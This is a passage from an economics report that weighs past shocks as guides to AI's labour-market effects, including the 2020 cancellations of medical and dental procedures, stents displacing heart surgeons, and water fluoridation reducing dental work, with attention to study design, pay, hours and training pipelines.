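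So both camps can compute the same number and defend it differently, and the defence determines which checks matter. If the argument rests on shares, a researcher should find out which shares drive the result and test those for earlier differences. In one immigration study that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-examined, migrants from Mexico accounted for half the weight in the estimate for workers with a high-school education. If the argument rests on shocks, the researcher should count them. The accounting example has an effective number of only about 2.5 shocks when each industry is weighted by its average share in the two towns, so chance could easily explain the result.

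Both sides accept that either condition would be enough. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (2024), Borusyak and colleagues recommend relying on shares only when they are "tailored" to the shock. The share of a city's people who came from a particular country mostly measures its exposure to new migrants from there, but an industry's share of local jobs measures exposure to almost anything that happens to that industry. Borusyak and colleagues therefore defend the well-known studies of Chinese imports on the basis of the shocks. Those studies also need to control for the total share of manufacturing in each place, because manufacturing was shrinking for other reasons. Adding that control in each period made the estimated job losses smaller.

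A single national shock, such as the cancellation of non-urgent procedures, affects medical specialties differently depending on the share of their work that is non-urgent. A study that compares specialties by this share must therefore argue that, without the cancellations, those with a lot of non-urgent work would have followed the same path as the rest. A recession that made patients postpone optional treatment would undermine that argument.

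### How a shock can mislead

Shocks often arrive together. When interest rates rise in the same months as a new technology spreads, a comparison between exposed and unexposed occupations can pick up the effects of both. Meng and Chen note that Tucker (2026) attributes up to a quarter of a 12.4 percent fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 24 to monetary policy. They also report similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Forecasters should ask for the same comparison on an earlier downturn, since it is an easy test to run.

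Governments also respond to large shocks, which can hide what employers would otherwise have done. If a subsidy pays firms to keep their staff, as several did in the pandemic, headcount will stay stable while the payments last. A forecaster who attributes this to employers' loyalty will underestimate layoffs from AI, unless a similar subsidy is likely. Employers who did not qualify, or the months after the payments stopped, are better evidence.

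Lee notes that response rates to official surveys have been declining, and the US household survey has no data for October 2025. Missing answers bias results most when people's chance of responding depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose 10 people in a profession of 100 lose their jobs, and 80 percent of those still working answer the survey but only half of the unemployed do. The responses would then include 72 people in work and 5 out of work, giving an unemployment rate of 6.5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

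Layoffs of low earners raise average pay, as in the driving-school example, and can hide a pay cut for everyone who stays. For example, a firm with four people on $50 an hour and six on $20 pays an average of $32. If it lays off three of the lower-paid workers and cuts everyone else's pay by 10 percent, the average rises to $33.43. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same individuals before and after the shock, including those who leave.

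Comparisons between places can also miss effects that all of them share. If a slump lowers accountants' pay by 6 percent across the country and by a further 2 percent in the worst-hit towns, the comparison finds only the 2 percent. Lee raises a related problem with workplace experiments on AI, which give credible results for the people studied but limited guidance on the wider labour market. Comparisons between places can also overstate losses, since someone who loses work in one town can often find it in the next, though that would be harder if AI reached both towns in the same year.

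### Demand, supply and price shocks

A fall in demand changes how much work there is without changing how willing people are to do it, so the resulting changes in pay and employment let us estimate the labour supply elasticity, η. Suppose accountants' pay fell by 9 points more in Northtown than in Southtown, and the number of accountants fell by 4.5 points more. Then η is about 4.5/9 = 0.5, which can be used directly in the formulas for AI.

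A supply shock, such as an influx of migrants or a wave of retirements, changes the number of people available while customers want the same amount of work at each price. It can't be used to estimate η, but it does show how many more workers employers take on when pay falls. That response is φε in the earlier formulas, although the measured figure will also include employers replacing equipment with people. Supply shocks can also show what happens to entry when senior people stay on. Mohnen (2024) found that in US areas where fewer older workers retired, young workers had lower wages and were more likely to be in low-skill jobs, but their unemployment did not rise.

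Price shocks, such as an insurer cutting the fee for a scan, are the easiest to mistake for a loss of demand, because both reduce the profession's income. But a fee cut doesn't change the number of patients to treat, provided insurance shields them from the price. Doctors may do more work to recover their income, or less because each service pays less, so a study of a fee cut measures how much work they choose to do at the lower fee.

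| Shock | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A large client closes | How numbers respond to pay (η) |
| Supply | Older workers delay retirement | How many more people employers hire when pay falls (roughly φε) |
| Price | An insurer cuts a fee | How much service professionals provide at a lower fee |

A study of fee cuts is poor evidence about what happens to a profession that runs out of work. It becomes relevant if AI makes scans quicker to read and insurers respond by paying less per scan.

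### Judging somebody else's analogy

When an article claims that AI will do to a profession what some past event did, these questions will expose most weak comparisons.

1. Did the event reduce demand, or did it change the supply of workers or the fee?
2. How many hours of work disappeared, and how does that compare with the equivalent fall in demand for AI once lower prices bring in extra orders?
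3. Who is the comparison group, and could displaced workers or customers have moved into it?
4. How far apart were the two groups' trends before the event, and would a gap of that size afterwards overturn the result?
5. If the estimate is a shift-share one, does the argument rest on the shares or the shocks, and how many of them drive the result?
6. What else happened in the same months, including government support?
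7. Do the pay figures follow the same people over time, and do the headcounts run long enough to include those who never entered?
8. Could people escape the past shock by moving somewhere that AI would also reach?

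## The cancelled procedures of 2020: hours, pay and layoffs in medicine and dentistry

In March 2020 American hospitals, clinics and dental offices stopped most work that could wait. The American Dental Association advised its members on March 16 to treat only urgent cases. Three weeks later, 79 percent of dental practices were seeing only emergency patients and another 18 percent had closed entirely (Nasseh and Vujicic, *Modeling the Impact of COVID-19 on U.S. Dental Spending*, 2020). In a survey of over 200 radiology practices, respondents estimated that imaging volume fell by 56 to 64 percent in April (Healthcare Innovation, *New Survey Finds Radiology Practices in Distress Because of COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2020).

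Ridley, in *Pandemic sharply impacted imaging volume, operations*, describes hospital systems where weekly imaging volumes began to drop in the eleventh week of 2020 and began to recover in the seventeenth. Researchers can also measure the slump in work relative value units (wRVUs), the standard unit of work in American medicine, which reflects the time and skill each service takes. Patel, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *A Global Review of the Impacts of the Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic*, cite a New York health system where the number of scans fell by 57 percent and wRVUs by 69 percent. The count of scans understated the loss because hospitals mostly postponed complex scans such as MRI while continuing simple X-rays.

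The shock reduced supply as well as demand. Patients stayed away out of fear, regulators told practices to stop, and some staff stayed at home to avoid infection or look after children. A surgeon who halved his fee in April 2020 would have gained hardly any operations. Researchers therefore can't combine pay and employment to estimate the labour supply elasticity, η, as they could after an ordinary slump. The pandemic also reached every profession at once, so most of the studies compare 2020 with 2019 and have no unaffected group.

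### Physicians worked less but kept their jobs

Hu and Dill (2021), in *Changes in Physician Work Hours and Patterns During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, followed 2,563 physicians from January 2019 to December 2020 and compared each one's answers over time. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Average weekly hours fell from 50.8 in January 2019 to 47.5 in May 2020 and were 47.8 in December 2020. The share of physicians on layoff rose from 0.05 percent before April 2020 to 0.45 percent afterward. The share working full time fell from 84 to 81 percent.

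The 6 percent drop in hours is much smaller than the 60 percent drop in scans, but it is an average across every kind of physician, including those in emergency rooms and intensive care. The survey has too few physicians to split them by specialty. The 6 percent also overstates the effect of the cancellations, because physicians' hours had been declining gradually for years. Closed schools and nurseries may have reduced hours too. The share of full-time women physicians with a child under five fell from 18 to 14 percent, while the share among men did not change significantly. AI will not close schools or nurseries, so a forecaster should not attribute the whole drop in hours to lost work.

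*Physician's Burnout and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kurzthaler, Kemmler and colleagues, 2021) surveyed Austrian specialists and general practitioners working outside hospitals later in 2020. Specialists reported that their working week had fallen by a quarter, from 38.2 hours to 28.6, while general practitioners reported 43.1 hours before the pandemic and 42.1 during it. Yet both groups had lost about a fifth of their patients in the second quarter. General practitioners were much more likely to be treating people with COVID-19, and new safety routines probably made each visit longer. Only about 5 percent of the country's general practitioners and 3.5 percent of its specialists took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, they show that hours need not follow patient numbers when the work per patient changes.

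### The support staff lost their jobs

Employers cut jobs for aides and technicians far more than for doctors. Bhandari, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of COVID-19 on Healthcare Labor Market in the United States*, calculated unemployment rates by occupation from the same household survey.

| Occupation | Unemployment rate, April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Dentists | 19.0% |
| Aides and assistants | 12.6% |
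| Technicians, including dental hygienists | 10.5% |
| Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar | 7.1% |
| Nurses | 4.0% |
| Physicians and surgeons | 1.4% |

Dentists are the exception to the ranking by training. Many own a small office, and when it closed, no larger organisation kept paying them. Their unemployment rate rose further in May but was zero in July, so they had lost work for only a few weeks.

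Unemployment varied by workplace as well as by occupation. Among all dental office workers, it rose from 4.3 percent in March to 41.3 percent in April, then fell to 8.9 percent by July. In physicians' offices it peaked at 9.5 percent. In hospitals, which had COVID-19 patients to treat, it reached only 4.4 percent in June. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that nurses did better than aides partly because hospitals could move nurses from one kind of care to another.

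Payroll records show a deeper loss of dental jobs than the unemployment rate does. Employment in dental offices fell 52 percent in one month, from 959,300 to 456,000, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. The unemployment rate leaves out people who are neither looking for work nor waiting for a recall, and Bhandari and colleagues estimate that 133,000 dental office workers left the labour force between March and April.

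Within a profession, employers protected their most established members. *Special Report of the RSNA COVID-19 Task Force* (Sharpe, Kuszyk and Mossa-Basha, 2020) gathers accounts from private radiology practices, where most American radiologists work. One Michigan practice cut the hours of its part-time staff so that full-time staff could keep their salaries, and most part-time radiologists had few or no shifts in April. Other practices ended the contracts of temporary radiologists and dismissed some associates who had not yet become partners. Several had offered jobs starting between March and July, then withdrew the offers, delayed the start dates or cut the salaries.

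These accounts come from informal conversations among radiologists, so they can't show how common each response was. They also suggest that support staff fared better than the unemployment figures would indicate, since Sharpe and colleagues report that radiologists often took pay cuts to protect the pay of technologists and nurses. Large medical groups did roughly the opposite. About 40 percent furloughed (put on temporary unpaid leave) some nurse practitioners or physician assistants, while more than half guaranteed salaries to limit pay losses, according to Siemsen (2021), a consultant at AMGA, the trade association for such groups.

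### Who bore the loss of income

AMGA's *Survey Finds Slight Increase in Physician Compensation and Sharp Decline in Productivity* covers 398 medical groups, mostly large ones belonging to hospital systems. In 2020, physicians' median output, measured in work relative value units (wRVUs), fell by 10.17 percent, while their median pay rose by 0.12 percent. Pay per wRVU therefore rose by 10.8 percent, although nobody had raised the rate. According to AMGA's *Provider Pay, Productivity Trends in 2021 Diverged Widely from Previous Year*, it then fell by 11.0 percent in 2021, when patients came back and groups withdrew their pay guarantees. Pay per wRVU was a misleading guide to demand because it moved in the opposite direction in both years.

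General dentists worked 16.6 percent fewer hours in 2020 than in 2019, and their net income fell by 17.9 percent, according to ADA News' *Pandemic's effect on dentists' net income revealed in new HPI research brief*, which reports work by the American Dental Association's Health Policy Institute. An owner's income would normally fall faster than the hours worked, because rent and equipment loan payments stay the same. If a practice takes in $1 million and pays $600,000 in fixed costs, its owner earns $400,000, and a 17 percent fall in receipts cuts that income by more than 40 percent. Owners can reduce some costs, but government relief probably did much to keep dentists' incomes from falling that far.

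The same arithmetic helps explain the most alarming figure about radiologists. In the report by Sharpe and colleagues, radiologists at the Michigan practice estimated that their pay for the whole of 2020 would fall by 40 percent. If a radiologist was paid only by the unit of work and had a normal year until mid-March, they would lose 40 percent only if their work stayed at half its usual level through December. A partner who also shares in the profits could lose that much from a milder slump. AuntMinnie correctly described the figure as one practice's estimate, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast for all radiologists.

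Radiologists as a whole did much better. Their average pay fell about 3 percent, from $427,000 in 2019 to $413,000 in 2020, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists suffered 3% salary dip during pandemic*. The figures come from a voluntary online survey by the medical website Medscape. Roughly 700 of its nearly 18,000 respondents were radiologists, and each year's respondents are different people. The true average fall could easily have been 1 percent or 6 percent, but it could not have been 40 percent.

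Losses also varied widely around the average. In the same survey, 13 percent of physicians across all specialties had a period with no income, 22 percent had their hours reduced, and 45 percent reported no harm to their finances or practice. Sharpe and colleagues distinguish practices that cut pay at once to match their revenue ("pain now") from those, often tied to large hospital systems, that drew on reserves and left any adjustment for later ("pain later"). Radiologists at some of the latter practices told them that nothing had changed, even though scan volumes had dropped substantially. The terms of a practice's pay contracts largely determine which of these happens.

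### What the relief money did

The federal government set aside $175 billion for hospitals and other health providers. Separately, the Paycheck Protection Program offered small employers loans that they did not have to repay if they spent most of the money on wages. Nearly 70 percent of the surveyed radiology practices applied for some form of relief. The Michigan practice received $500,000 from the payroll programme, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, advanced it $90,000 for services it had yet to provide. Dentists received an average of about $95,000 each.

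The Health Policy Institute found that national dental spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by 1.8 percent in 2020, from $145 billion to $142.4 billion. The 2020 total included $8.7 billion in relief money, and excluding that money, the decline was 7.8 percent, according to ADA News' *HPI*. The 7.8 percent figure does not account for patients whom dentists might not have treated without the relief. In April 2020, 46 percent of dentists told the American Dental Association that they would probably have to sell their practice or file for bankruptcy if the restrictions lasted through August. If even some of them had done so, spending would have fallen further.

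It is harder to tell how many jobs the loans saved. More than 300,000 health jobs came back in May, mostly in dental offices, according to KFF's *Nearly 1 in 10 Health Care Workers Lost Their Job*. The loans rewarded employers for rehiring, but many states let dental offices reopen at about the same time. Without a comparison group, the monthly totals can't separate the two effects. A forecaster who uses 2020 to predict how quickly employers rehire should treat the speed of this recovery as an upper limit, because most of these employers had both returning patients and a subsidy.

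### Forecasts made in the first weeks

Forecasters in April 2020 knew how deep the fall was but had to guess how long it would last. The Radiological Society of North America warned on April 15 that practices might see volumes fall by 50 to 70 percent "over the coming months" (*New Articles Reveal COVID-19 Impact on Radiology*, 2020). That was right for April. At Mednax, a large company that employed radiologists, volume was down 50 percent that month but had returned to about 90 percent of its earlier level by the end of June, Healthcare Innovation reports. Over the quarter, its volume was down 29 percent, a loss of about 7 percent of a normal year's work.

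The dental forecast was much less accurate, and we can see why because Nasseh and Vujicic published their assumptions. They predicted that dental spending in 2020 would be 58 to 66 percent below the level expected before the pandemic. The actual shortfall from that level was about 4 percent, or 10 percent without the relief money.

Their measurement of the slump was sound. Surveys of dentists implied that practices were collecting 7.9 percent of their usual income. Nasseh and Vujicic assumed that this would last from mid-March to mid-June, a period that normally accounts for about 26 percent of the year's dental spending. The shutdown itself would therefore have reduced the year's spending by 24 percent. The remaining 34 to 42 points of the predicted loss came from their assumption that spending would then climb gradually until at least January 2021.

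They based that path partly on the recession of 2007 to 2009, after which dental spending never returned to its earlier trend. But in a recession people postpone dental work because they have lost income, and many continue to do without it. In 2020 they postponed it mainly because dental offices had closed. At the April rate, the shutdown of nearly two months would have cut the year's spending by about 16 percent. The actual shortfall without relief was only 10 percent, so patients seem to have made up around a third of the missed treatment before the year ended. Nasseh and Vujicic called their projections highly uncertain and planned to revise them, but even their least pessimistic scenario overstated the decline more than fivefold.

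Forecasts of AI's effects can fail in the same way. An early adopter's experience may give a reliable figure for the time AI saves, but the forecast can still be badly wrong about how fast other employers follow or how many extra orders arrive. It helps to report separately how much of a predicted loss comes from measurements and how much from assumptions about adoption and demand, as in the dental example.

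### Remote work as a test of what AI could replace

Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI used the pandemic for a much larger forecast, of what would happen to the economy if AI could do every task that people can do from home. He put these at 34 percent of all job tasks. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is well above 1, firms can produce nearly as much by using more remote work and less on-site work. When it is below 1, on-site work limits output, and adding more remote work soon achieves little.

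About a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because some people stopped working. Barnett inferred from this that remote work replaces on-site work easily. He fitted a standard production formula to US data since 2008 and estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt". With σ = 10, multiplying remote work by 100 to 1,000 would raise output more than tenfold. With σ = 0.5, his formula implies that even unlimited remote work would raise output only about 1.5 times, or 1.9 times if half of the displaced remote workers moved to on-site jobs.

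The evidence for a high value of σ is weak. The tasks that moved home in 2020 were the easiest to move, so their success is little evidence about a plumber's or a surgeon's tasks. Government payments also propped up spending, and official output figures may miss a loss of quality, as Barnett acknowledges for doctors' video appointments. At medical groups, those appointments surged in the second quarter of 2020 and then declined as patients returned in person. The people working at home had also previously worked in the office and already knew their customers and colleagues, so moving them home did not test whether software could replace them.

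Eberly, Haskel and Mizen, using different methods, found less substitution. They studied the first months of the pandemic and estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between home and workplace tasks, is more than one. Across the six countries with suitable data, output fell by 14 log points (13 percent), and they calculate that it would have fallen by 26 (23 percent) if people had been able to use only what was at their workplaces. In radiology, most of the surveyed practices could already read scans remotely before 2020, and another 22 percent set up remote reading during the pandemic, so a radiologist's location does little to protect that part of the job.

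### Who left and who never came

The cancelled procedures of 2020 reduced physicians' hours within weeks, but reduced their pay only where contracts allowed it and hardly affected their employment. For aides and dental assistants, employers cut jobs first. Because the slump was so brief, it is weaker evidence of how demand affects entry into and exit from these occupations.

The number of people leaving health care rose and stayed high. *Job Flows Into and Out of Health Care* (Shen, Eddelbuettel and Eisenberg, 2024) used administrative records that cover more than 95 percent of American workers. In 2018 an average of 5.9 percent of workers in health care and social assistance left the sector each quarter. The rate rose to 8.0 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and was still 7.7 percent at the end of 2021, although exits from other sectors had returned to normal by then.

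The two peaks had different causes. In early 2020 the whole increase came from people who left without another job, and fewer than usual moved to other sectors. By the end of 2021, the rate of moves to other sectors was 38 percent above its 2018 level. Employers were short of staff by then, and health workers were exhausted and could often earn more elsewhere. Those later exits were not a delayed response to cancelled procedures, so a forecaster who includes them will overestimate how many people leave a profession that runs out of work.

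*Tracking Turnover Among Health Care Workers During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Frogner and Dill, 2022) found a similar rise in the household survey, counting only full-time workers who became unemployed or left the labour force. On average, 3.2 percent did so before the pandemic, 5.6 percent from April to December 2020, and 3.7 percent in the first ten months of 2021. Aides and assistants had the highest rate throughout. Physicians had a low rate, but theirs was the only one that rose in both periods.

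Longer records suggest that some physicians did leave for good. In *Trends in Physician Exit From Fee-for-Service Medicare*, Neprash and Chernew (2025) counted physicians as leaving when they did not bill Medicare for a year. Adjusted for age, 1.8 percent left in 2010 and 3.6 percent in 2023. The rate spiked in 2020 and 2021 and was still higher in 2023 than in 2019. The rise began long before the pandemic, and Neprash and Chernew can't distinguish doctors who retired from those who stopped seeing Medicare patients, so the spike is better evidence of early departures than the long trend is.

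Radiologists' leaders had expected the opposite. In the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2020*, Geraldine McGinty of the American College of Radiology predicted a poor job market for newly trained radiologists because a recession and falling share prices would lead older radiologists to postpone retirement. Sharpe and colleagues made the same prediction, citing the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and thought that hard-hit subspecialties such as breast imaging might lose some of their appeal.

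Patients returned before these predictions could be tested. Applied Radiology's *Coping with COVID* (2022) reports that from March 2021, volumes of every type of scan at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's outpatient imaging department exceeded their earlier levels, and refilling vacant posts took two to three times as long as before. ADA News' *HPI survey shows general dentist income declines due to rising expenses* reports that dentists worked 4.5 percent more hours in 2022 than their average before the pandemic, and that more than a third described themselves as overworked or too busy to see everyone who asked for an appointment. Neither case is evidence that trainees ignore a slump, because demand had recovered by the time they had to choose.

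Training did suffer, but for a different reason. The director of radiology at the same Alabama hospital said that schools had closed and suspended the clinical placements that new imaging staff need. Shen and colleagues found that hiring into health care dipped in the first half of 2020 and then rose above its 2018 level. Their figures cover everyone who took a job in the sector, from cleaners to surgeons, and would not show a student's switch from radiology to psychiatry.

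## Lasting falls in demand: heart surgeons after stents and dentists after fluoridation

In 2020, patients came back before students had to decide whether to avoid medicine or dentistry. In two earlier episodes, the lost work did not return. American heart surgeons lost much of the demand for their main operation to a procedure that cardiologists perform, and dentists had fewer cavities to fill after towns added fluoride to the drinking water. Both professions still required a licence, and the records cover enough years to show who entered and who left.

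### How stents took work from surgeons

Fatty deposits can narrow the arteries that supply the heart. In a bypass operation, a surgeon opens the chest and attaches a healthy blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past the blockage. A cardiologist, who treats the heart without open surgery, can instead widen the artery with a tiny balloon and leave a mesh tube called a stent to hold it open, as the Mayo Clinic explains.

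American surgeons performed 28 percent fewer bypass operations in 2004 than in 1997, while cardiologists placed 121 percent more stents, according to Medical Xpress' *Cardiothoracic surgeons projected to be in short supply by 2025* (2009). The fall lasted, and Healio's *Over 13 years mortality declined after CABG but not after PCI* (2020) reports that the rate of bypass operations dropped from 159 per 100,000 adults in 2003 to 82 in 2016. The later decline can't all be due to stents, because cardiologists were doing fewer procedures too. *Stability after initial decline in coronary revascularization rates* reports that the rate of stent and balloon procedures fell from 353 per 100,000 adults in 2005 to 277 in 2009, then stayed steady.

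Most of the early growth in stent procedures was new work. Between 1997 and 2002, American angioplasty and stent procedures rose from 916,000 to 1.2 million, while bypass operations fell from 607,000 to 515,000, according to figures in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Even if every lost bypass had become a stent procedure, the lost bypasses would account for only about a third of the increase. The less invasive treatment brought in more patients, as a lower price would, but they went to cardiologists, so surgeons gained no work from them.

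Cardiologists also decided which patients saw a surgeon. Physician's Money Digest's *The Changing Face of Cardiac Care* (2003) describes a Maryland group of cardiologists who hired their own surgeons and referred patients to them. The surgeons they had previously used went from performing 110 bypass operations a month in the late 1990s to 25. Other surgeons gained much of that work, so the drop reflects a change in referrals more than a change in national demand.

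### Established surgeons kept operating

In a national sample, the number of hospitals offering bypass surgery rose from 212 in 2001 to 241 in 2008 even as the number of operations fell, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Trends in Coronary Revascularization Procedures*. The median number of bypasses per hospital fell by 28 percent, according to The Hospitalist.

When a profession shares out a shrinking workload, its members keep their jobs but may lose skill. *Oversupply of Cardiothoracic Surgeons* (2004), a surgeon's essay on CTSNet, cites a study of Medicare bypass patients in which 4.0 percent died when their surgeon had more than 162 cases a year and 5.4 percent died when their surgeon had fewer than 101. Some of that gap may exist because better surgeons attract more referrals. Still, a forecaster who expects a profession to absorb AI by giving everyone less work should ask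 how much practice its members need to stay skilled.

Surgeons who stayed busy took on more heart valve and lung operations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Number of cardiac surgery jobs falling*. Henry (2009) reports in *Shortage of cardiothoracic surgeons expected* that valve procedures grew by 28 percent over about a decade. The extra work did not make up for the lost bypasses, and more surgeons became hospital employees to protect their incomes, according to MDedge's *Cardiac Surgery Specialty Faces Transformation*.

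### Trainees turned away

In the United States, heart surgeons traditionally completed five years of general surgery and then a two- or three-year fellowship in cardiothoracic surgery, which covers the heart, lungs and chest. A national matching system assigns applicants to fellowships, and *Comparison of cardiothoracic surgery training in usa and germany* (Tchantchaleishvili, Mokashi and colleagues, 2010) reports its results.

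| Year | Places | Applicants | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 146 | 197 | 96% |
| 1999 | 137 | 156 | 93% |
| 2004 | 141 | 161 | 94% |
| 2005 | 138 | 134 | 88% |
| 2007 | 126 | 91 | 67% |
| 2008 | 130 | 96 | 67% |

The number of applicants to heart surgery training programmes fell by a fifth between 1996 and 1999, but the programmes had started with more applicants than places and still filled 94 percent of places in 2004. In 2007, a third of places were empty. Someone who tracked only filled places would have missed most of the warning. Programmes cut places by just 14 percent between 1996 and 2007, although 90 percent of the graduates who answered a 2004 survey wanted fewer places.

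That survey, reported in *Cardiothoracic Surgery Resident Education* (Salazar, Ermis and colleagues, 2006), also found that 12 percent of the 69 graduating residents looking for a job, about eight people, had no offer. The figure is widely repeated as 12 percent of all 88 graduating residents. According to *Update on Cardiothoracic Surgery Resident Job Opportunities* (Cooke, Kerendi and colleagues, 2010), the share of job-seeking graduates with at least one offer fell from 83.5 percent in 2006 to 64.6 percent in 2007 and 61.6 percent in 2008. Only about half of residents answered the 2006 survey, while all of them answered the later two, so the drop between 2006 and 2007 is uncertain. The 2008 survey also took place in April, before training ended, so some of those without an offer presumably found one later. Over the same three years, the share of residents who would recommend the specialty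 rose from 46 to 71.5 percent, perhaps because those with doubts had stopped applying.

Canada is an example of how a small fall in demand can shut out newcomers. Bypass rates fell by only 2.8 percent between 1998–99 and 2002–03. Yet the head of cardiac surgery at a Toronto hospital, quoted in CMAJ, estimated around 2005 that 10 to 15 newly certified surgeons had no full-time work, in a profession of about 140. If careers last 30 years, about five of the 140 retire each year, and new surgeons can fill only those five jobs. A 2.8 percent fall in work removes the need for about four surgeons, or most of a year's openings.

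### Medicare cut the fee at the same time

Fees for bypass surgery fell over the same years. According to Physician's Money Digest, Medicare paid a surgeon about $4,000 for an average bypass in the late 1980s and $1,850 in 2002. Henry reports a 38 percent drop between 1996 and the late 2000s. If every insurer had followed Medicare, 28 percent fewer operations at a 38 percent lower fee would have cut surgeons' income from bypasses by 55 percent, with the lower fee accounting for more than half of the loss. Students who avoided heart surgery could have been reacting to the drop in operations or the drop in fees.

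Job offers help separate the effect of falling demand from that of Medicare fee cuts. A fee cut doesn't reduce the number of operations hospitals need to perform, so it doesn't explain well why graduates had no offers. After an earlier Medicare cut in 1987, thoracic surgeons did more bypasses and recouped about 70 percent of their lost income, according to AHRQ's *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*.

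Applications for training later recovered even though fees kept falling. *Two Decades of Declining Medicare Reimbursement in Cardiac Surgery* (2023) reports that Medicare's fee for a bypass fell by 44 percent after inflation between 2000 and 2022, and that fees for heart operations generally fell fastest after 2015. Yet the number of applicants rose from 160 in 2012 to 269 in 2021, according to *The Current and Future Landscape of Cardiothoracic Surgery in the United States* (Bravo, Kronquist and colleagues, 2025). This suggests that job prospects mattered more to trainees than Medicare's fees, although the growing number of surgeons on hospital salaries may also have noticed the cuts less.

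Pay is the least well documented outcome. Fierce Healthcare gave an average of $419,980 in the mid-2000s. Becker's *The 20 physician specialties with the highest, lowest annual compensation in 2026* (2026) gives an average of $749,707 for thoracic surgeons, the second-highest of any specialty, from a survey by Doximity, a network for doctors. Consumer prices rose by more than half in between, so the real gain is probably 10 to 15 percent, though the two averages come from different surveys. Neither average shows how far pay fell in the worst years.

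### The shortage that forecasters expected by 2020

In 2009, as graduates struggled to find work, the journal *Circulation* published a forecast that the United States would be short of heart surgeons by 2020. Researchers at the Association of American Medical Colleges projected that demand would rise by 46 percent between 2005 and 2025, mainly because the population over 65 was growing quickly. They expected supply to fall by 21 percent because half of all surgeons were over 55 and nearing retirement. They projected a shortage even if bypass surgery disappeared entirely.

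The projected supply of surgeons fell because so many were expected to retire, not because the model assumed low recruitment. The baseline assumed that 130 surgeons would finish training each year, well above the 84 who had entered in 2007, as Lendner points out. The model was also run with 75 and 150 a year, and supply fell even at the higher number.

By 2021 the number of practising surgeons had grown from 4,000 to 5,200, according to Henn, Mokadam and colleagues in *How we Solved the Shortage of Cardiothoracic Surgeons*. Bravo and colleagues use a lower count of 4,449 for the same year, and Daniel, DeCamp and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding our thoracic surgery workforce*, cite estimates of 4,000 to 4,200, so some of the growth may come from different definitions. But all of these counts are well above the roughly 3,300 surgeons that the forecast implied for 2020.

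The 2009 model's largest error was in retirement. With 130 people entering each year, its forecast of a 21 percent fall over twenty years implies that about 170 would leave annually. Henn and colleagues put the actual average at 31. That rate cannot last, since at 31 departures a year the profession would take more than 140 years to replace its members. Surgeons seem to have postponed retirement. Daniel and colleagues found that the average age of those renewing their certification between 2018 and 2024 was 60, although their sample leaves out surgeons early in their careers. Many of the retirements forecast in 2009 may still be coming.

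Forecasts for the coming decades depend on the same assumption about how many surgeons leave each year. Bravo and colleagues expect a 12 percent shortage by 2050, with 127 surgeons entering each year and 133 leaving, a figure they took from the earlier projections. Starting from 4,449 surgeons in 2021, their assumptions give about 4,300 in 2050. If 31 left each year instead of 133, there would be about 7,200, close to the 7,000 that Henn and colleagues think the country will need. In 2016 a team at the same university, Ohio State, warned of a severe shortage by 2035 (Medical Xpress, *Critical shortage of cardiothoracic surgeons anticipated by 2035*, 2016).

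Recruitment recovered slowly, helped in part by a change in training. From 2007, some hospitals offered a six-year programme that students could enter straight from medical school. In 2012 it drew 80 applicants for 20 places, while the traditional fellowships had 90 applicants for 102, according to *Emerging alternative model for cardiothoracic surgery training in India*. Bravo and colleagues report that programmes filled 80 percent of all places in 2012 and 100 percent in 2022. The number of trainees rose from 230 in 2008–09 to 519 in 2022–23, but this overstates the growth in new surgeons because the new programme keeps each trainee for up to three times as long. About 127 trainees graduated each year from 2018 to 2022, 13 percent more than in 2012.

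Heart surgery training now has more applicants than places. In the 2026 match, all 98 traditional fellowships filled, and 64 of the 164 people who ranked the specialty first did not get a place, according to NRMP's *Thoracic Surgery and Vascular Surgery* (2026). The six-year programmes had 110 applicants for 56 places and filled them all, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Surgery Residencies Generate High Interest, Fill Rates in 2026 Match* (2026).

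### What fluoride did to dentists

Experiments in the 1940s and 1950s found that adding fluoride to drinking water cut tooth decay by 50 to 70 percent, though more recent estimates are much smaller. American communities adopted fluoridation at different times, and *Equilibrium effects of public goods* (Ho and Neidell, 2009) uses these differences to study dentists from 1974 to 1992. It compares dentists with physicians in the same county as the share of residents with fluoridated water changed. Physicians are a useful comparison because they face the same local incomes and population growth, but fluoride does not reduce their work.

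| Outcome | Estimated effect of going from no residents with fluoridated water to all |
|---|---|
| Dental offices per resident | −9% |
| Employees of dental offices per resident | −37% |
| Employees per dental office | about −25% |
| General practitioners' share of dentists | −3 percentage points |

The national effect was much smaller, because the share of Americans with fluoridated water rose by only 8 percentage points over the period. Ho and Neidell estimate that this rise reduced the number of dental offices by less than 1 percent and the number of their employees by 2 to 3 percent. Dental offices mostly stayed open with fewer staff, much as heart surgeons kept working but did fewer operations. The jobs lost were probably mainly those of assistants, hygienists and receptionists, since a dentist who owns an office is not usually on its payroll.

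The estimated 9 percent loss of dental offices depends entirely on the assumption that dentists and physicians would otherwise have followed the same trend. In the main regression, counties that fluoridated gained 0.026 physicians' offices per 1,000 people, and dental offices lagged behind physicians' by the same amount, so the number of dental offices did not fall relative to other counties. The estimated loss of employees is more secure, because leaving out the physicians still gives a fall of about 28 percent.

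Some dentists moved to nearby counties. When counties within 40 miles fluoridated their water, a county gained dental offices and staff. The gain in employees was about a third as large as the loss from fluoridating the county's own water. County-level estimates therefore overstate the loss to the profession as a whole.

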